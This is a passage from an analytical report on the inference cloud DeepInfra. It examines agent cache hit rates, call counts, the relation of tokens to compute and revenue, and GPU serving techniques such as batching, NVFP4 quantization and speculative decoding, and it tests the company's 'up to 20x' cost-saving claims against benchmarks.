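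Zhu and colleagues then used the recorded pauses to estimate how long a provider should keep the text. The hit rate would be 85.4% if the provider deleted the text after one minute, about 94% after five minutes, and 98.6% after an hour. Keeping it for an hour takes about 2.7 times as much storage as keeping it for five minutes. DeepInfra's paid cache retention offers both five minutes and an hour, and the results suggest that the hour mostly helps people who leave an agent waiting.

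All 43 developers used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI and came from the researchers' own circle, so other companies' traffic may look different. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to DeepInfra's business, running Claude Code with two mid-sized open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, on a server with two NVIDIA H100s. They tried each model with and without reasoning on five sets of test tasks, which included data analysis, web research and software engineering. Between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input came from the cache, depending on the model and the tasks.

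Yuan and colleagues got those rates by limiting the number of agents running at once so that all their histories fitted in the GPUs' memory. With up to 15 agents working on command-line tasks, the hit rate was 98.9%, but with 20 the memory ran out, the hit rate fell to 16.8%, and each request produced text 44% more slowly. The drop is steep because the agents keep pushing each other's histories out of memory just before those histories are needed again. A provider can avoid this by adding memory, moving old histories to cheaper storage or accepting fewer requests. A high hit rate therefore depends on both what customers send and how well the provider runs its servers.

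Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, followed one engineer who used Claude Code for ten weeks. The engineer's 42 sessions contained 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% of them cached input. The model read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote. One engineer is a tiny sample, but the result is very close to what Zhu and colleagues found with 43 developers.

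The study also shows that the calls were so large because most tasks began with a long history left over from earlier ones. Cached text per call grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task. Even simple questions therefore used many tokens. When the engineer asked for help understanding something, the agent usually answered without using any tools, yet the median request of this kind used 182,000 tokens.

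Hit rates can be much lower elsewhere. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, compared two 28-day periods of one developer's work at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron. The hit rate was 99.3% with Claude through Anthropic's API and 86.4% with GLM, an open-weight model on the company's own GPUs. The developer also switched to a different agent program between the two periods, which may explain part of the gap.

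*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range, based on measurements of ten kinds of agent. Claude Code reached 99% because it only adds text to the end of its history. A research agent that rearranged its material at every step got 1% or less.

About 95% is a good estimate of the cache hit rate for coding agents. DeepInfra hasn't published its own rate, and it also serves chatbots, games and batch jobs, which probably reuse less text.

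### Do agents really make 50 to 100 calls?

In the announcement, DeepInfra wrote that agents "can require 50–100+ model calls per task". The studies suggest that agents make that many calls in long tasks but far fewer in most tasks.

Developers' requests in TraceLab took 8.8 calls on average. Half of the requests needed at most one call after the first, and about one in a hundred needed 86 or more further calls. The single engineer's tasks took about five calls each. The average across the ten applications that Chang and colleagues tested was 14 calls.

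Test tasks tend to take longer. In most of the combinations that Yuan and colleagues tried, the agent averaged 12 to 62 rounds between the model and its tools per task. The exception was Gemma without reasoning, which averaged 109 rounds on one set of data-analysis tasks and once reached 786. It got stuck trying to edit files, making 2,757 attempts across those tasks, of which 95.4% failed. With reasoning on, it averaged 18 rounds on the same tasks. An inference cloud bills for failed attempts too, and their tokens count towards its weekly total.

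DeepInfra's range fits better if a task means a whole working session. Sessions in TraceLab averaged 84 calls, but a few very long ones pulled up that average, and half consisted of a single request. DeepInfra may also have customers whose agents run for hours without a person involved, which would make many more calls than a developer's assistant. The company hasn't published any data on this.

A small number of calls can also use many tokens if each one carries a long history. Five calls that each carry 150,000 tokens of history use 750,000 input tokens. In the worked example, an agent starting from scratch would need about 30 calls to use that many.

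### How much of the traffic comes from OpenClaw and similar agents?

DeepInfra estimates that agents "like OpenClaw" produce nearly 30% of its weekly volume, which would be about 1.5 trillion tokens. OpenClaw is a program that does office work for its user. It sends the task to a model, then searches the web, reads and writes files or runs commands according to the model's replies until the job is done. It works with open-weight models, so its users can use one hosted by a company like DeepInfra. Chang and colleagues, for example, ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

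DeepInfra didn't explain how it identifies an agent. Kanapin has said the company doesn't log customers' prompts, so it may rely on the account, the name of the calling program or the pattern of requests. All of these would miss some agents and wrongly count some other software as agents. The wording also makes it unclear whether the 30% covers every agent or only personal assistants like OpenClaw.

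The number is believable, though. The engineer in the ten-week study used about 99 million tokens a week, so 15,000 people working that way would use about 1.5 trillion. If agents on DeepInfra have the same mix of tokens as those in TraceLab, more than 1.4 trillion of their weekly tokens are cached input and only about 5 billion are output. That would be about 8,000 output tokens a second, compared with 8.3 million a second for all tokens on DeepInfra.

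### Tokens and computing work

500 Global calls tokens per day "a key metric for inference". It is a reasonable way to follow one company's growth if its models and customers stay much the same, but a poor measure of how much computing the company does, because some tokens take far more computing than others.

One reason is that models differ in how much arithmetic they do per token, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters they use for it. Llama 3.3 70B uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion for each input token. A provider could move its customers from Llama to DeepSeek and process almost nine times as many input tokens with the same arithmetic.

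Reading and writing tokens also take different amounts of time. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, output made up less than 2% of the tokens but took 91% to 98.6% of the model's running time. Most of the input was already cached, so there was little new text to read.

Cached tokens still require some computation, because the model reads the stored results each time it generates a token. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that in a typical call with about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens, reading the cache used 3.7 watt-hours, and processing the same text from scratch would have added another 9.3. By this estimate, a cached token takes a bit more than a quarter of the energy of an uncached one but sells for about a tenth of the price.

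These figures come from a mathematical model that nobody has checked against measured electricity use for prompts this long. The researchers also had to guess how large the closed models are. For the whole ten weeks, their method gives about 250 kilowatt-hours, while EcoLogits, an existing method that ignores input tokens, gives about 10. If two methods can differ 25-fold on the energy used by the same requests, we can't tell much from a weekly token total alone about how heavily DeepInfra's GPUs are used.

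Energy use also depends on habits unrelated to the amount of useful work done. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that the engineer could have cut energy use by about 60% by starting every task in a new conversation. The token count would have fallen too. A model that stores less data per token, as the newest DeepSeek models do, should also reduce the energy needed to re-read earlier text.

### How much revenue could the tokens bring in?

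Token counts are just as weak a guide to revenue. Fireworks (2026) reported in a July press release that its annualised revenue had grown fivefold in a year while daily tokens had not quite tripled, from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion. Its revenue per token therefore nearly doubled. At OpenRouter, which charges a flat fee of about 5%, revenue per token fell by around 60% as customers moved to cheaper models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

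Outsiders can only estimate DeepInfra's revenue by multiplying 260 trillion tokens by a range of plausible average prices. Two of the prices below come from other companies' figures. Fireworks passed $1 billion in annualised revenue at 40 trillion tokens a day, which is about $0.07 per million tokens. OpenRelay reportedly had $10 million in annualised revenue at 5 trillion tokens a month, or $0.17 per million. The OpenRelay price is less reliable because it comes from a second-hand report, and the company was growing so quickly that the revenue and the token count may describe different weeks.

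The other prices come from price lists. A request to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 10,000 input tokens, none of them cached, and 500 output tokens earns DeepInfra $0.22 per million tokens before its promotional discount. Kimi K3 is far more expensive, but with TraceLab's mix of cached input, new input and output it would average $0.44. Zhu and colleagues estimated that their developers' traffic would cost about $40,400 at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices, or $0.73 per million tokens.

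| Average price per million tokens | Basis | Revenue from 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $0.07 | Fireworks' revenue and volume | $18 million |
| $0.17 | OpenRelay's reported revenue and volume | $43 million |
| $0.22 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, nothing cached | $57 million |
| $0.44 | Kimi K3, TraceLab's mix | $115 million |
| $0.73 | Anthropic and OpenAI models, TraceLab's mix | $191 million |

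The bottom row is almost certainly too high, because DeepInfra mainly sells open-weight models that cost much less than the ones in TraceLab. Peng and colleagues got a similar price for Claude, $0.57 per million tokens, despite list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output, because caching cut their bill by 88.6%. The Kimi K3 row is probably also too high, since it would require all of DeepInfra's customers to use one of its more expensive models.

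DeepInfra's valuation also suggests that the lower rows are more likely. Fireworks' investors valued it at $17.5 billion, or 17.5 times its annualised revenue. At the same multiple, Forge's $263 million valuation estimate for DeepInfra would imply annual revenue of about $15 million. This check is rough because investors might pay a lower multiple for a smaller company, which would mean DeepInfra's revenue was higher. It seems most likely that the tokens DeepInfra was processing in May 2026 brought in between $15 million and $60 million a year.

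There is no sign that DeepInfra's revenue per token was collapsing. If token volume grew at a steady rate between the Series A and the Series B, it rose about 2.8-fold in the first four months of 2026. The company said its revenue tripled over roughly the same period. But volume may not have grown steadily, and some of the revenue came from renting out GPUs.

Agents probably bring in a smaller share of DeepInfra's revenue than of its tokens. In an extreme case, all of DeepInfra's traffic would use Kimi K3, agents would have TraceLab's mix of tokens, and everyone else would send 10,000-token prompts with nothing cached and get 500-token answers. Agents that accounted for 30% of the tokens would then bring in only about 5% of the revenue. The real gap is probably narrower because other customers use the cache too.

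## How does an inference cloud get more tokens from each GPU?

A GPU costs about the same per hour whether it produces a thousand tokens or ten million. An inference cloud can therefore greatly reduce its cost per token by producing more tokens per hour, without paying less for hardware.

### Why one request wastes most of a GPU

A GPU has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. In decode, it fetches them again for every new token, and the fetching usually takes far longer than the calculation.

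A simple example is Llama 3.3 70B, which uses all of its weights for every token, running on a server with eight H100s. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 70 gigabytes. The eight GPUs together can read 26.4 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes at least 2.65 milliseconds. Computing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the server can do in less than 0.01 milliseconds at the H100's advertised speed. With only one request running, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

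Batching puts them to work. The server gathers requests from many customers and produces one token for each of them every time it reads the weights. Ten requests need ten times the arithmetic but still only one read, so the cost per token falls by nine-tenths. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time for one pass through the model as

time per pass = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

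Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth (how fast the GPUs read their memory), b the number of requests in the batch, and C the number of operations per second. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long when b = p × C ÷ (2 × B), which is about 300 requests for an H100 with one-byte weights. The size of the model cancels out. Beyond 300 requests, a larger batch makes every customer wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

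That formula leaves out the KV cache. Requests can share a read of the weights, but each has its own cache, which the GPUs have to read in full for every new token. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 3.3 gigabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. The table shows the lowest possible cost per million output tokens if each H100 costs $2 an hour, the rate Erdil uses.

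| Requests in the batch | Cost with very short prompts | Cost with 10,000-token prompts | Tokens per second for each user, 10,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.78 | $12.34 | 360 |
| 10 | $1.18 | $1.73 | 257 |
| 100 | $0.12 | $0.67 | 66 |
| 170 | $0.07 | $0.62 | 42 |
| 300 | $0.04 | not enough memory | – |

With long prompts, the cost barely falls beyond 100 requests, because the GPUs spend most of their time reading caches. At about 170 requests, the server's 640 gigabytes of memory are also full.

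Very long prompts cost more to serve. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, has 100,000 tokens of context, and reading the cache alone costs at least $6.06 per million output tokens at any batch size. DeepSeek-V3 stores about a sixth as much per token, so Erdil expects it to cost roughly a sixth as much in the same situation. Companies like DeepInfra therefore benefit greatly from the much smaller cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which needs 9 megabytes for a prompt that takes 3.3 gigabytes in Llama.

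Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead, because one read of the weights serves all 10,000 tokens of the prompt. On the same server, the read still takes 2.65 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes at least 88, so batching several prompts together saves almost no time.

Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B uses about 17% of a GPU's arithmetic capacity in decode and probably 50% or more in prefill, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token. Roughly in line with that, DeepInfra charges three times as much for output as for input on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and five times as much on Kimi K3.

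### Faster answers cost more

In the table, going from 10 to 100 long-prompt requests cuts the cost by about 60%, but each user's text arrives at a quarter of the speed. A provider has to balance cost against speed.

An inference cloud can recover some speed by splitting the model over more GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries. In Erdil's simplest version of the calculation, this delay grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. Past a certain number, adding GPUs makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, that number is 26 H100s, at which the model generates about 234 tokens a second.

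This implies that the top speed of a model that uses all its parameters falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Erdil checked this rule against published results for Google's PaLM models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The fit is good, though Erdil suspects that some omitted effects happen to cancel out.

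Erdil's full model also accounts for network bandwidth limits and other delays. It predicts that a sensible setup for Llama 3 70B, with seven H100s and 136 requests in a batch, would run at 107 tokens a second and cost $0.27 per million tokens. To match what providers were offering in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value speed very highly, so that a token's value rises with roughly the third or fourth power of its speed.

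InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open-source benchmark, shows the same trade-off. It repeatedly tests popular models on many kinds of GPU and records the cost at each speed. In one setup described in *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Some customers pay extra for speed. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 with about 2.5 times the speed at 6 to 12 times the price.

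Memory bandwidth also stops being the limit at very high speeds. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has to read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token in a four-bit format. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 3,000 tokens a second for a single user. The fastest result with ordinary serving software was 181 tokens a second, on a more expensive system, because the GPUs lose time starting and finishing thousands of small steps. SemiAnalysis also tested TileRT, software that merges these steps into one continuous program, and got 340 tokens a second from eight B200s. TileRT handled only one request at a time, so it suits a premium service but not one that sells tokens cheaply.

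### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large open-weight models now use only some of their parameters for each token. These mixture-of-experts models have many small networks, called experts, in most of their layers, and a router picks a few experts for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of almost 19.

The saving on memory reads is much smaller, because different requests need different experts. If the router picks one expert in 32 at random, the share of experts that a batch of b requests needs is

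1 − (1 − 1/32)^b

according to Erdil. One request needs 3% of the experts, ten need 27%, and a hundred need 96%. The provider also has to keep all of the experts in memory, even the ones that few requests use.

Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches. In a batch of 100 requests, each expert handles only about three. Keeping an H100's arithmetic units busy takes about 300 requests per expert, or almost 10,000 requests at once. Providers with heavy traffic on each model therefore have an advantage. DeepInfra presumably runs the less popular models in its large catalogue well below their best efficiency.

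Expert parallelism makes large batches practical by placing different experts on different GPUs. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. When the model is spread over 32 GPUs, each GPU holds and reads about 21 billion of them. Five separate eight-GPU servers would each have to read a full copy of the model.

But expert parallelism requires the GPUs to send each token to wherever its experts are and collect the results, repeatedly, as the token passes through the model. Each GPU in an ordinary eight-GPU server can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but the rate between servers is usually 50 to 100 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs at the higher speed, which makes wide expert parallelism much more attractive, but they cost more per GPU. The tokens in small batches also spread unevenly over the experts, so some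 GPUs wait while others are overloaded.

The benefit of a rack depends on the speed customers want. With DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens a second per user, Patel and colleagues found that each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a smaller server. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage was almost gone.

For GLM-5, the rack's advantage over the B200 disappeared sooner. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* lists a peak of 10,949 tokens a second per GPU, compared with 4,134 for the B200 in its *Running GLM-5 on B200*. But at 50 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.33 on the rack and $0.17 on the B200 server.

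### Storing weights in four bits

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the GPU has less data to read. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scale that 16 neighbouring weights share, for an average of 4.5 bits. If a provider converted every part of GLM-5 from eight bits to NVFP4, the weights would shrink from 744 gigabytes to about 420. The freed memory can hold more KV caches, which allows larger batches. Blackwell GPUs can also calculate directly with four-bit numbers, which Hopper GPUs can't.

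In Erdil's model, the estimated cost of running Llama 3 70B on H100s falls from $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights to $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 also raises the speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cuts the number of GPUs needed from 13 to 4.

Those estimates assume Hopper GPUs, so they don't include the faster four-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* gives an idea of how much the arithmetic adds by comparing NVFP4 with INT4, another four-bit format. A B200 peaked at about 1,800 tokens a second with INT4 and 3,900 with NVFP4. Both formats need a similar amount of memory, so most of the difference must come from the arithmetic and the software written for it.

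Quantization introduces rounding error, which can make a model's answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower in four bits than in eight on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They warned that the test is too easy to reveal much, and that developers often tune their quantized models on it or on similar problems.

Sultanbekova (2026) writes in *How DeepInfra Built on NVIDIA's Inference Stack and Why It Paid Off* that DeepInfra converts models to NVFP4 with NVIDIA's ModelOpt tool "without meaningful accuracy loss", but the post includes no test scores.

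### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to get more than one token from each read of the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt.

The check compares the probability q that the draft model gave a token with the probability p that the large model gives it. The server always accepts the token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had rated too low. The output follows exactly the same probabilities as it would without the draft model, so this method doesn't lower quality unless a provider loosens the check to go faster.

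If each guess has probability a of passing and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a)

If each of four guesses has an 80% chance of passing, the result is just under three tokens. Erdil measured pass rates of 70% to 90% within the Llama family and calculated that speculative decoding would about double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token.

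Multi-token prediction does the same job without a separate draft model. The developer trains extra output layers in the large model to make the guesses. DeepInfra uses this method on models that support it, and also uses Eagle, a form of speculative decoding.

In one test by Patel and colleagues, multi-token prediction cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, with no significant loss of accuracy. This more than fourfold reduction is larger than the extra tokens per pass would usually give, probably because a server that produces text faster can also handle a larger batch while giving each user the same speed.

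Guessing tokens helps much less when batches are already large, because the GPUs have little idle computing capacity and the work spent on rejected guesses is wasted. In a mixture-of-experts model, the guessed tokens may also need different experts, so the GPUs have to read more weights to check them.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same GPUs process prompts and generate answers, a new prompt interrupts everyone else's answers. In the Llama example, a 10,000-token prompt takes 88 milliseconds of arithmetic, about as long as six rounds of decode for a batch of 100, so all 100 users would see their text pause.

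Many large services avoid this by using one group of GPUs for prefill and another for decode. The prefill group processes the prompt and sends the finished KV cache to the decode group, which generates the answer. Engineers can then choose a different batch size and way of splitting the model for each group.

NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates such a system by deciding which machines handle each request and transferring the KV caches. It can also move older caches out of GPU memory and send a request to a machine that already holds the cache for the start of its prompt. This routing especially helps agents, which can take nearly all of their input from a cache.

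A setup in NVIDIA's *GLM-5 NVFP4* combines all of these methods on 20 GB200 GPUs, four for prefill and 16 for decode. It produces about 16,800 output tokens a second across 512 simultaneous requests, or about 33 per request. Each request in that test has 1,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, so decode needs most of the GPUs.

For agents, NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* assumes 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, and offers versions with and without separate prefill machines.

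The right split between the two groups is hard to keep. If customers switch from writing long stories to summarising long documents, the decode GPUs have too little work while prompts queue for prefill. Moving the caches also takes time, though often not much. Llama's 3.3-gigabyte cache would take about 8 milliseconds to move over eight fast network links, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 9-megabyte cache would take almost no time.

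Sultanbekova says DeepInfra uses Dynamo to separate prefill from decode and to route requests to existing caches. In February, DeepInfra also described keeping some KV caches in ordinary computer memory and splitting a model differently depending on the request. Neither post gives the saving from any one of these methods.

Multiplying the best published savings from each method would give the wrong total, because the methods draw on the same idle capacity and the software has to support the combination. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X, a rival to Blackwell, did well with some of the methods in isolation but fell far behind NVIDIA when combining four-bit weights, wide expert parallelism and separate prefill.

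### The savings reported for Latitude

The most specific evidence of DeepInfra's efficiency is the case of Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon. According to NVIDIA, DeepInfra cut the cost of a large mixture-of-experts model from 20 cents per million tokens on Hopper to 10 cents on Blackwell, and then to 5 cents with NVFP4.

NVIDIA doesn't name the model. DeepInfra's February post gives the same three costs for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are used for each token. Those sizes match Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so that is probably the model, at least in DeepInfra's comparison.

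NVIDIA also doesn't report how long the prompts were, how fast each player received text, how many requests ran at the same time, or how much of the input came from a cache. Any of these could change the result more than the switch to Blackwell did.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists costs for one model at three speeds. On GB300 racks, the cost rises 20-fold, from $0.009 per million tokens at the slowest speed to $0.179 at the fastest.

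The mix of tokens has a similar effect. In a test with 8,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output, GLM-5 costs $0.17 per million tokens on B200s. Its successors cost about $0.029 on the same GPUs in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, even at twice the speed for each user. The second test replays sessions from coding agents, in which a cache could supply about 99% of the typical request.

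NVIDIA says the cheaper service kept "the accuracy that customers expect" but reports no test of this. It's unclear whether the figures are DeepInfra's costs or Latitude's prices, and they are suspiciously round. Shruti Koparkar, who works on AI product marketing at NVIDIA, told VentureBeat that the speeds providers publish reflect ideal conditions, and advised customers to test several providers with their own traffic.

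Even so, a fourfold saving is believable. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* made almost the same comparison in May 2026, with a named model and a stated load. At 80 tokens a second per user, GLM-5 cost $1.06 per million tokens on H200s with eight-bit weights and $0.29 on B200s with NVFP4. The H200s cost 3.2 to 3.7 times as much as the B200s at every speed the H200s could reach.

The two results differ in where the saving came from. In the Latitude case, the new GPUs and the new number format each halved the cost. For GLM-5, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* attributes a gain of about 1.2 times to the hardware and 2.4 to 3.0 times to the NVFP4 version. The NVFP4 version also used faster software for part of the model, so not all of its gain came from the format.

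Five cents is also a plausible cost. In the autumn of 2026, SemiAnalysis put the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at 4.4 cents per million tokens on B200s with four-bit weights, down from about 7 cents in September. That figure is for 100 tokens a second per user, and a slower service would cost less. But InferenceX assumes the hardware costs of a very large cloud company, and DeepInfra probably pays more. This kind of InferenceX test also uses random text with no caching, which overstates the cost of serving real traffic.

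Sultanbekova's second example is DeepSeek V4. DeepInfra ran the model on Hopper GPUs when it came out, then moved it to Blackwell, where one B300 handled a workload that had needed four H200s. Sultanbekova calls this "4x better performance", but SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour and an H200 costs $1.22. One B300 therefore costs a bit less than half as much as four H200s, so the cost per token roughly halved. It fell somewhat further if, as Sultanbekova says, the B300 was also faster.

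DeepInfra was presumably running a smaller version of the model in this example, because the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, can't fit on a single B300. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take up at least 800 gigabytes at four bits each, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory.

### Where "up to 20x" comes from

DeepInfra used the 20x figure for different things in three posts. In the February post, it claimed "up to 20x cost reductions" from combining mixture-of-experts models with Blackwell. In its press release of 4 May, it attributed "20x improvements in inference cost efficiency" to early use of Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, with Dynamo. In a post the same day, Kanapin wrote "up to 20x" and described Vera Rubin as "upcoming". Only the February post gives a baseline.

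| Model | GPU and format | Cost per million tokens | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, all in use | H200, format not stated | $1.00 | – |
| 400 billion, 17 billion in use | H200, eight bits | $0.20 | 5 times cheaper |
| 400 billion, 17 billion in use | B200, eight bits | $0.10 | 10 times cheaper |
| 400 billion, 17 billion in use | B200, NVFP4 | $0.05 | 20 times cheaper |

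A fivefold saving in this table comes from switching to a different model. DeepInfra didn't invent mixture-of-experts models, and a customer could have made the same switch without leaving Hopper. The saving is modest given that the new model does about 24 times less arithmetic per token, as expected when the GPUs still have to read most of the experts. DeepInfra doesn't compare the quality of the two models. A customer that already uses a mixture-of-experts model would get a fourfold saving, the same as Latitude.

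The claims in May might just be this figure with Vera Rubin added to the description. If they are new, at least part of the 20x was a forecast, because Kanapin's wording shows that Vera Rubin hadn't arrived.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) published the first independent analysis, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, in July. They estimated that Vera Rubin running DeepSeek R1 produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as current GB200 racks at up to 100 tokens a second for each user, and about three times as many at 200 to 250. They based this on results that the GPU cloud CoreWeave had measured on a pre-production rack, and they hadn't been able to verify those results.

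Combined with the fourfold saving from Hopper to Blackwell, that would make Vera Rubin roughly 6 to 12 times cheaper than Hopper for the same model. The estimate is rough because it combines results for different models and servers. A 20-fold saving would require a fivefold gain over Blackwell, which Ibarra and colleagues found only at 300 tokens a second, a speed at which a GB300 rack could barely run the model.

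NVIDIA has since reported much larger gains. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* describes NVIDIA's own tests with coding agents, in which the cost per token was up to 35 times lower than on Grace Blackwell racks. Vera Rubin may well do better with long agent sessions, since it has more memory bandwidth. But the 35-fold difference probably applies at a speed close to the older system's limit.

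In an article on its inference software, NVIDIA says that separate prefill, wide expert parallelism, NVFP4 and multi-token prediction together raise the output of a Blackwell GPU by up to 20 times, compared with the same generation of GPU without those methods. DeepInfra's February figure is also 20x, but it is a cost comparison that starts from Hopper and includes a change of model, so the match is a coincidence and neither figure confirms the other.

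### How InferenceX compares

InferenceX is the best available check on these claims, although NVIDIA and AMD lend hardware for it and their engineers help tune the tests. The table shows DeepInfra's fourfold saving beside InferenceX's results. It also includes two comparisons with the H100, an older Hopper GPU with less memory than the H200. One, from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5*, uses MiniMax-M2.5. The other, from Patel and colleagues, uses DeepSeek R1 on Blackwell racks.

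| Change of hardware and format | Model | Times cheaper per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, eight bits, to B200, NVFP4 | Unnamed, 400 billion parameters | 4 | DeepInfra |
| H200, eight bits, to B200, NVFP4 | GLM-5 | 3.2 to 3.7 | SemiAnalysis |
| H200, INT4, to B200, NVFP4 | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | up to 3.0 | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, eight bits, to B200, NVFP4 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.0 to 8.2 | SemiAnalysis |
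| H100 to Blackwell NVL72 racks | DeepSeek R1 | 9.7 to 65 | Patel and colleagues |

A 20-fold saving from hardware and software alone is therefore possible, but the evidence for it comes from NVL72 racks serving each user at high speed. The 65-fold result is for 116 tokens a second per user, and it falls to 9.7-fold at 40. DeepInfra's February comparison used eight-GPU HGX B200 servers, for which the saving over the H200 is three- to fourfold.

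Comparing against immature software can inflate a reported gain as much as comparing against old hardware. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro ran 110 times faster on AMD's MI355X after 26 days of work, because the first working version had produced only 20 tokens a second per GPU. NVIDIA reported that software improvements cut the cost of running DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell to a fifth within about a month. Much of that software is open source, so DeepInfra and its competitors get the improvements without writing them.

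## Does owning the hardware make tokens cheaper?

In the Series B post, Kanapin wrote that DeepInfra owns and operates GPUs in eight US data centres. Kanapin said this gives the company better efficiency and "more predictable latency" than big clouds that rely on "spot or rented capacity".

Spot capacity is spare hardware that a cloud company rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice. A service built on it could easily have erratic response times. But a company that rents whole machines on a fixed contract has nearly as much control over them as an owner does, so the latency claim is mostly an argument against renting spot capacity. Kanapin gives no measurements for either claim.

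The big clouds are also an odd target, because they own most of their hardware, though they do rent some. Microsoft, for example, accounted for 67% of the GPU cloud CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### Who owns the buildings?

In December 2026 DeepInfra's homepage advertised "Our Hardware. Our Data Centers." DeepInfra owns the hardware, but almost certainly not the buildings. Most companies of this size use colocation, which means putting their own servers in someone else's building and paying for space, power and cooling. DeepInfra does this for DeepCluster. Its chief executive, Nikola Borisov, worked in a similar way at imo, where he bought the servers and negotiated contracts with data centres, as he describes in Future Ventures' podcast interview *Why the Real AI Battle Isn’t Training—It’s Deployment*.

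The funding also suggests that DeepInfra doesn't own the buildings. The rounds it announced before the Series B totaled $26 million, which wouldn't pay for eight buildings as well as the GPUs inside them.

DeepInfra has announced one expansion since May, the Toronto site. The press release, in StorageNewsletter's *DeepInfra Expands AI Inference Capacity with First International Data Center in Toronto* (2026), specifies B300s for the site and says further sites abroad are "under evaluation". StorageReview's *DeepInfra Opens 1.7MW Toronto Data Center With 1,000+ NVIDIA B300 GPUs* describes what the cluster will do "once operational", so the GPUs may not have been running when DeepInfra announced the opening in July. In December the homepage still mentioned only US data centres, either because nobody had updated it or because Toronto wasn't yet serving customers.

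### What does an hour on an owned GPU cost?

DeepInfra doesn't publish what it pays for hardware, but the three-year and five-year DeepCluster prices give a way to estimate it, because they cover both the machines and their upkeep. Three years is 26,280 hours and five years is 43,800. If H is the hardware cost per GPU and r is the hourly running cost, then

H ÷ 26,280 + r = $2.99

H ÷ 43,800 + r = $1.98

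The solution is about $66,000 for the hardware and $0.47 an hour for everything else. The $66,000 should include the GPU's share of the server and the network linking the servers, but not storage, which DeepInfra sells as an extra.

This assumes the hardware price and running cost are the same in both contracts. If DeepInfra gives five-year customers a discount on its fee, the true hardware cost is lower than $66,000. The prices date from May 2026, and a new buyer might pay more.

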